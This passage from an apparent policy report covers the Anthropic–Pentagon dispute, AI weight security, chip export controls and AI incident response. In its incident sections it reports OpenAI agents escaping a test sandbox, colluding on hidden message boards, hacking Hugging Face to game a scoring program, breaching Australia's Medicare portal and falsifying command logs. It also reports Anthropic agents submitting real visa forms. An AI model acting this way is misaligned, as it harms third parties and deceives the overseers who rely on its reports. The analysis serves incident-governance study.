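Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them in August. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary planning sabotage. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had no access to the model once the military had installed it, as engineers who ran the Pentagon's systems could probably have told Michael in March. The government dropped the claim in court.

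Lin also found that Hegseth had not shown he considered milder measures, as the law requires, and that Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. She concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and his threat to use the DPA was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government conceded that no statute authorized his ban on all commercial activity with the company.

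The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The majority also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech, had caused the ban, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety.

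Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" showed that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts, and warned that officials could now designate any contractor that enforced terms they disliked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software firm that can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the ruling, that firm could count as a risk because it could deny the government access.

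For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

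### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgment above that of Congress and the voters. There was also a practical objection, that a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael told the court that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

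Michael argued more broadly on CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so a tool they can't use to develop weapons is itself a risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for an advocacy institute that supports the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology.

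Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He presented the two limits as a judgment about a gap in the law and about what the technology could do safely, which its maker is well placed to assess. He did not claim a right to keep the contract.

The government is right that a supplier should not approve individual operations. But "all lawful uses" protects the public only as well as the law does, and Rozenshtein traces the whole dispute to Congress's failure to set rules for military AI. The principle that elected officials should decide justifies hiring another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with. Hegseth went further than that principle supports. The D.C. Circuit accepted a reason for going further within the Pentagon: a "clean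 break" avoided a slow review of every system that used Claude. That reason would not cover a contractor's use of Claude for unrelated private customers.

### What the pressure achieved

The threats did not make Anthropic drop its two limits, but they may have worked better on its rivals. Rozenshtein wrote in February that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A government can play suppliers off against one another like this, but not if only one company has a sufficiently capable model, as might happen in the first months after a capability jump.

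A designation would not help against a company with a dangerous unreleased model, because the company could still train and use the model even though the government could not buy it.

The dispute also showed how much the government would still depend on a company it had coerced. The military could keep using the version of Claude it already had, and reportedly did so in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. But Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so changing it means training a new model. A court can order a company to do that work, but it can't easily tell whether reluctant engineers are doing it well, and some of them might resign. The Pentagon's fear of hidden sabotage, for which Lin found no basis in March, would be more reasonable if the company were being forced to do the work.

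Less than six weeks after Trump's order, the government wanted Anthropic's help. On April 7 the company announced that it would use Mythos, a model with hacking skills, for cyber defense. It briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access, and the NSA reportedly began using the model. Anthropic chose to cooperate, but a more resentful company might have waited for an order, and under today's voluntary arrangements officials would have had few good ways to issue one.

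The effect on other firms is harder to tell. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Both groups expressed these fears in support of one side in a lawsuit. Cooperation between the companies and the government survived, since Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, and OpenAI told the administration its worries about Astra in August.

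It could still suffer in less visible ways. Michael, who is designing the system through which companies will report their failures, cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason to call the company a security threat. That may make executives less willing to report embarrassing near misses.

The court cases took months even on an expedited schedule. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but took five and a half months to give her final ruling, and the D.C. Circuit took more than six. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days from early March to remove Claude. That deadline would have fallen around September 1, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled the removal lawful. Rozenshtein expected that if Hegseth had used the DPA instead, Anthropic would have obeyed under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and asked a judge for a temporary block within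 days.

In an emergency over a dangerous model, the government would have to win that first hearing with whatever record it had. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on social media several days before Michael wrote the memorandum meant to justify them. A playbook could require a technical check of the main claim, a written finding on whether milder measures would work, and a lawyer's approval before any official announces a decision.

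## How could advanced AI be protected from theft and hostile use?

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over the terms on which the military could use Claude, but a foreign intelligence service that copied Claude's weights could use the model without agreeing to any terms.

A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the company may never notice the theft. Even if it does, nobody can find and delete every copy. The company can suspend a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot cut off a thief, who can also train the model to stop refusing requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that, besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and chips to run it on. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Stealing a model also avoids the cost of training it, which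 was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. Running GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words.

In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

### RAND's five levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessed passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of them against other targets. The team then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably hold off:

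| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

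Level 5 offers a weaker assurance than the other levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

The size of frontier models makes them harder to steal. Suppose a model is two terabytes and the company limits its data center's outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second. That is enough to send customers a lot of text, but a thief would need more than 18 days to copy the weights, even using the whole connection. RAND adds that most employees who use a model never need to read the full weights, so a company can let them run it through an interface that makes copying difficult.

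Outsiders can't be confident which security level the companies have reached. *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting weights, said their positions were "of course not publicly stated anywhere". The indirect evidence is not reassuring. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not designed to stop states that targeted the company specifically, so it did not claim level 4 or 5. In August 2026 OpenAI had to pause some internal work on Astra because it fell short of the company's stricter requirements.

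The standards are unfinished. At a July 2026 workshop (NIST 2026), speakers presented separate standards for levels 3 and 5, along with a framework from CAISI. That month NIST also published a first draft on the subject, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, has since proposed a national programme to reach level 5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A president should therefore assume, until someone proves otherwise, that a determined foreign state could steal the best American models.

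### What government can add

A company can buy better locks, but it cannot read a foreign spy agency's messages or order a background investigation by the FBI. Each form of government help also has costs:

| Measure | Speed | Openness | Foreign talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Short delays while officials clear secrets for release | Companies can't explain some decisions | Foreign staff may be unable to read the warnings |
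| Personnel vetting | Months for a full clearance | Staff answer questions about their private lives | Heavy, since clearances normally require citizenship |
| Counter-intelligence | Little | Staff report their foreign contacts | Innocent people may feel under suspicion and leave |
| Testing of defenses | Some engineers' time and possible outages | Results stay secret | Little |
| Secure sites | Years to build, and slower work inside | Outside researchers lose access | Some sites may exclude non-citizens |
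| Secrecy orders | Teams repeat work they can't read about | Severe | Foreign colleagues lose access to research |

Sharing threat intelligence with AI companies is probably the most useful thing a government could do for the money. National security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a company that plans only from published cases will underestimate what a state can do.

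RAND's experts also broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese firms. Vetting only the few people who can copy the weights would do much less harm than vetting everyone at an AI company, a drastic step that could exclude many top researchers. MacroPolo, a research group, found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States.

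The same approach would not work for research ideas, because a company can't confine them to a few employees without slowing its own research. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such ideas and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. A rival that learns a better training method still has to pay for the training, so the harm is less immediate than when weights are stolen.

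Counter-intelligence would have to cover chip companies too. On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told House members under oath about his relationship with a Chinese executive. US officials say she had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency. A lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) said Huang had left his phone and other devices in a room with her but had no reason to believe she took anything. Huang has said he did not think she was a spy. Regular security briefings for such executives would cost very little.

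Government hackers could also test a company's defenses with its consent. These tests should include the decision to shut a system down, because companies hesitate to contain an intrusion when doing so means losing compute time, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the amount of data AI systems move, according to the same paper. Existing standards rarely require shielding against the faint signals that equipment gives off, except at classified sites. New data centers could include this shielding, but companies won't want to replace existing ones they have just spent billions on.

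The government has limited legal power to make AI companies keep their methods secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office, at a defense agency's request, forbid an inventor to disclose an invention for a year at a time, and the government has kept more than 6,000 such orders in force in recent years. But an AI company can avoid the Act by keeping a training method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. Officials can't classify the method on their own authority either, because the 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. To restrict disclosure, they would need a contract with the company or a new law resembling the Atomic Energy Act.

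Such a law would also keep independent researchers from checking whether a powerful model was safe. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew the order within months, after his university protested. A short voluntary delay in publication, with a named official who must justify any extension, would be a better first step.

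### Chips as a second line of defense

Export controls on chips can serve as a security measure, partly because a state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and with fewer chips it can run fewer copies. The controls also limit how much compute a rival has for training its own models. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The bureau's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

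A license rule requires an exporter to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Until recently, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It applies when a data center anywhere in the world gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

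Suppose a Malaysian data center orders 1,000 H100s and plans to rent them all to a Chinese company's subsidiary. A seller who knows this needs a licence. BIS expects sellers to keep records of how the data center checks its customers, so not asking doesn't protect them. If the center won't answer the seller's questions, the seller must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the center first serves Japanese customers and switches to the Chinese one a year later, it needs a licence then. BIS counts chips at linked sites together, so splitting them between two such sites doesn't avoid the requirement.

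Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or videos. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets the reporting conditions.

The rule has a less secure legal basis than an ordinary chip ban. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to give it that authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, an argument it would not need if the bill became law.

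The same rule removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had never enforced the classification. An American company that wants to run its best model in a poorly guarded data center abroad now faces no licence rule specific to weights.

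### Sales to China and smuggling

The United States still bars sales of its most advanced chips to China, but in January 2026 it began considering licences case by case for the H200, an older but powerful Nvidia chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. Officials approved nearly 880,000 chips of this class, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. More than 30 per cent were for firms the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. One approved buyer's registered address was an empty building, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

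Few of these chips have reached the mainland, partly because China restricts their import to help its own chipmakers. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November when Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

Many more chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, attributes about 22 per cent of China's AI compute in 2026 to smuggling and 24 per cent to chips rented abroad, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Huang used to say there was no evidence of diversion. After his December testimony, lawmakers said he had conceded that it happened, but their accounts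 differed on whether he meant Nvidia's own chips (The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026)).

Enforcement has been thin. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, though Congress has since funded more, and there should be 20 by the end of 2026. Mint describes an officer's visit to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's servers. Prosecutors allege that the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China and showed the officer dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. The new rule could also encourage smuggling, because some small data centers with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to send their chips to China than to look for new clients.

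### Do the controls delay China or push it towards self-reliance?

Huang argues that export controls help Nvidia's Chinese rivals, and some evidence supports this. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the home market by the time the first H200s arrived. The Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT) notes in its *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) that restrictions have also led Chinese developers to get more out of each calculation.

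But China does not yet make enough chips to replace those it cannot buy. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Feith, a former National Security Council official, said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Chinese customers can therefore be short of compute even if most of them buy from Huawei.

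Beijing's limits on H200 imports weaken the argument that selling China more chips would discourage it from building its own industry, since China may restrict imports even when Washington permits them. Export controls are most useful if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, before China can make enough advanced chips. If AGI is decades away, the lost sales and the added incentive for Chinese firms to develop their own chips matter more.

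Chip controls do not block every route to American AI capabilities. Mint reports that researchers in both countries put the American lead over China at only about six months, despite the much larger gap in compute. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as part of a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI companies can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities and sharing suspicious usage patterns with rivals, but stronger protection for model weights would not stop it.

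### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and outside researchers can examine how the model works. But publication is as hard to reverse as theft. If someone later discovers that a model can help design a virus, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who kept a copy of the old one can still use it. Users can also remove a model's refusals with a modest amount of further training.

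Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the six-month American lead is a rough guide to how soon a new capability might become available to everyone. The lead is an estimate of overall ability, and the gap in a particular skill such as hacking could be shorter. New capabilities could take longer to become public if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models.

An American president can't prevent a Chinese company from publishing a model, and a ban on publication at home would probably face the free-speech objections that Bernstein raised over encryption software. Testing before release is more promising. The administration's framework leaves out open models, although they need this testing most, because the days before publication are the last chance to act on a bad result. Officials could offer to test an open model's ability to assist with cyberattacks and biological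 weapons, and ask the developer to delay release if the results were alarming.

### Giving defenders a head start

If models with comparable hacking ability can be downloaded within about six months, defenders have roughly that long to repair the flaws a new model can find. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No model the institute had tested before had finished it. The simulated network had no one watching for intruders, so the result is stronger evidence of the danger to a poorly defended clinic than to a large bank.

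Anthropic gave that version of Mythos to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, before any general release. The company says the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Early access lets the makers of widely used software fix such flaws for all their users. It also favours the partner firms, and each partner's account is another target for someone who wants to use the model for attacks.

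After a software flaw is repaired, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, so releasing a repair endangers anyone who is slow to install it. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. The cyber clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June can tell them which repairs are urgent, but a utility with one part-time technician still needs someone to install them. A government that gives software companies 30 days' early access should also pay for people to help such utilities during those 30 days.

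Some protections work even against flaws nobody has found. Operators can disconnect pumps and power switches from the public internet, keep backups offline and practise restoring them. These steps cost money and are inconvenient, because an engineer may have to drive to a site instead of logging in from home. But a water plant can keep running after an attacker has taken over its computers if staff can still open the valves by hand.

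## What could a government do while an AI incident is under way?

Suppose an American cloud company investigates an unpaid bill and finds 400 AI chips rented in the name of a small design firm, whose owner knows nothing about the rental. For nine days the chips have been running a language model that matches no product on sale. The model has been writing programs and sending them to servers in several countries. The cloud company's engineers think it is an AI company's unreleased model, but they can't tell whether a thief copied the weights, an employee is running the model secretly, or the model copied itself there.

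Officials would have to handle an AI incident in stages: detection, notification, attribution, containment, recovery and review. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a similar sequence and relates it to NIST's guide to ordinary computer security incidents. In practice the stages overlap, because officials may need to contain a model before they know where it came from. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence of what can go wrong.

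### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on these models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The technical report by OpenAI gives this sequence:

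| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
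| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied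 four private collections of source code.

The incident began with a badly made test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They had misunderstood it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

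Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which cites Reuters. Two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised on July 16 that its agents were responsible, four days before the date in the company's own account. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena and other states asked for information, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its first public statement about the attack, OpenAI said Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

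### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI's staff had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, early on September 10, Australian time, 83 days after the breach.

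OpenAI sent its email about the breach to an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff saw it about 36 hours later and began checking it after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of it until nine days after it was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

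OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised on October 6 to an Australian parliamentary inquiry into breaches. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The government has set up a task force on the breaches and is considering a compulsory reporting law.

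### Detection

The cloud company in the invented case made its discovery through an unpaid bill. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, but it doesn't normally look at what the customer computes. The government would see even less. The NSA watches foreign networks, CISA helps monitor the networks of civilian federal agencies, and the FBI usually needs a court order to look at a private customer's data.

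A 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection depends mostly on AI companies' own tests before release and monitoring afterwards, with little independent checking. Neither method would catch a copy of a model running where its developer can't see it. The researchers also want governments to track compute, which would give officials a better chance of noticing 400 chips with no plausible user.

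OpenAI already had several alarms before the July attack, so more would not necessarily have stopped it. One team saw the message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July 5 outage did not realize it existed or understand why it mattered. In the Medicare case, there was no alarm. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

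Someone also has to decide when an odd event becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in AI companies' published safety policies. Researchers have proposed scales that could help. Stix and colleagues grade incidents by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes warning levels that rise from isolated odd behaviour in products to large-scale harm that nobody can correct.

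That scale relies heavily on "production incidents", meaning trouble with models already in use. An escaped research model was never in production, so officials who followed the wording closely might rate it too low until it did damage. A simpler and better trigger for the cloud case would be that a frontier model is running on computers its developer did not choose. Writing such thresholds need not take years. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's standards committee released a draft response guide for generative AI in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025.

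### Notification

The cloud company doesn't know whose model it has found, so it would have to call each of the leading AI companies or find an official who could. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also lets it give the customer's files to the government without a warrant only in limited circumstances, such as an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Its lawyers might spend the first evening deciding whether the emergency exception applies when the model hasn't hurt anyone.

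The AI company may have no duty to report either. California's SB 53 requires companies to report stolen weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but in the first hours the company might not know whether this had happened. The Future Society, an advocacy group, points out that California, New York and the European Union all require incident reports, but no US federal plan sets out what should follow.

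Federal officials now claim that AI companies must report incidents. On October 9, Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that the Super Intelligence Force had told companies to disclose incidents after Anthropic's agents submitted visa forms to the State Department. According to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), the Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalty. Seven weeks later, companies were still deciding "how, when, and what to report" (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

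Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty to report AI incidents. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a company that had claimed its model couldn't help an amateur hack a power station would have to report evidence that an amateur had nearly done so with the model's help, even if the power supply was never interrupted.

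As written, the proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would miss the model in the cloud and both real incidents. Even if it had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have saved only about four of the twelve weeks, because the other eight passed before OpenAI's staff recorded the breach.

### Why compulsory notification is contested

The strongest argument for compulsion is that victims can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. Services Australia's portal stayed vulnerable for nearly three months, and a malicious intruder could have used the same weakness in that time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that AI harms are easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record.

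Within 24 hours, a company could report what it has seen, which systems may be at risk and whom to call, and leave the cause for a later report. Keeping the first report short would reduce the risk of error, which is one objection to reporting early. OpenAI waited to tell Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and a company that named the wrong culprit on the first night could lead officials to pursue the wrong country.

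Companies also fear that an honest report will be used against them. OpenAI published a detailed account of the July attack and faced questions from state prosecutors. METR, which investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation, admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced its judgment in drafting its report. Congress could protect a company's first notice of an incident from use in lawsuits, as it did for companies sharing information about Y2K, while leaving the company liable for the incident itself. Prosecutors and victims would probably object to broader protection.

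Requiring companies to report the incidents they discover can also discourage them from looking. OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of old records, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A rival that didn't search its records would have nothing to report and would look safer. This is a further reason to make companies review their agents' records regularly. Smaller companies would find that expensive, so the requirement should probably depend on how capable a company's agents are and how much internet access they have.

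There is less agreement about which incidents are minor enough for a company not to report. In the visa case, Hoefer explains, Anthropic's model had to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. But the behaviour resembles the start of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents with impossible tasks also went looking outside their test environment. A monthly summary of near misses would let officials see such patterns without needing an urgent alert for each incident.

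### Attribution

In the cloud case, the FBI would lead the search for whoever was responsible, using warrants and subpoenas, while the intelligence agencies looked for signs of a foreign state. The AI companies could help establish much faster who had developed the model. Each could compute a digital fingerprint of its unreleased models' files, and investigators could compare these with the fingerprint of the copy on the rented chips without anyone handing over weights. A match would identify the developer, but a failure to match would not rule out any company, because further training changes the fingerprint.

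Even when officials know who made the model, they still need to find out how it got to where it was found. If spies stole it, the government would want to know what else they took. If it copied itself, officials would need to look for other copies and warn every company with a similar test environment. Officials should keep these possibilities open at first, because in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise a wrong guess about the attacker could have ruined cooperation with China.

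In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the culprit by contacting each other directly and comparing evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and it had come across the same account in its own investigation. Two companies that distrusted each other might need the FBI to compare their evidence.

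Investigators can't rely entirely on an agent's own record of what it did. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to have run, though always on a small scale. For the rented chips, the cloud company's network logs would be better evidence, if the model could not have altered them.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code, according to IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media. It had to use an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A government could prevent this problem by arranging beforehand for approved investigators to use models without those safeguards.

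### Containment

The cloud company could act first, since its contract almost certainly lets it suspend an account that breaks its rules. It should block the account's connections to the outside, copy the evidence and then stop the model. Switching the machines off immediately would erase whatever was in their memory.

If the company refused, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the data or the machines. It could also use a warrant to remove harmful programs from other people's computers, as it did in 2021 when it deleted intruders' software from hundreds of American email servers without first telling their owners. A judge would want evidence of a crime, which is simple enough to provide if a thief may have taken the weights, but might become harder if investigators found that no person had intended the incident. CISA can issue emergency directives, but they bind only civilian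 federal agencies.

More drastic measures would reach more copies of the model but do more harm to other people:

| Measure | What it would stop | Who else would suffer | How soon service could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account or service | The copies running there | Its legitimate users | Minutes to hours |
| Cut off a data center | Contact between any copies inside and the outside world | Every other customer in the building | Hours to days |
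| Shut down wider networks | Contact between copies in different places, though each could keep running | Hospitals, banks, emergency services and the investigators themselves | Days, with lasting losses |

Cutting off a large data center site could disrupt many services. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's cluster of data centers in northern Virginia disrupted messaging apps, games and banks, including banks in Britain, for much of a day. Officials who wanted to isolate such a site would need to know which hospitals and payment systems relied on it, and only the operator is likely to have that list. They would also need to rely on the operator's consent or on uncertain legal powers, because the emergency statutes do not clearly cover a domestic data center in peacetime.

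Egypt's government shut down most of the country's internet in January 2011 to hinder protests. The OECD estimated that five days without it directly cost at least $90 million, in an economy that used the internet far less than America's does today. A US president who wanted to shut down the internet during an AI incident would have to proclaim a war or a threat of war under the Communications Act. The shutdown might also fail, since a copy of the AI model could keep running on a local machine and reconnect when the network came back.

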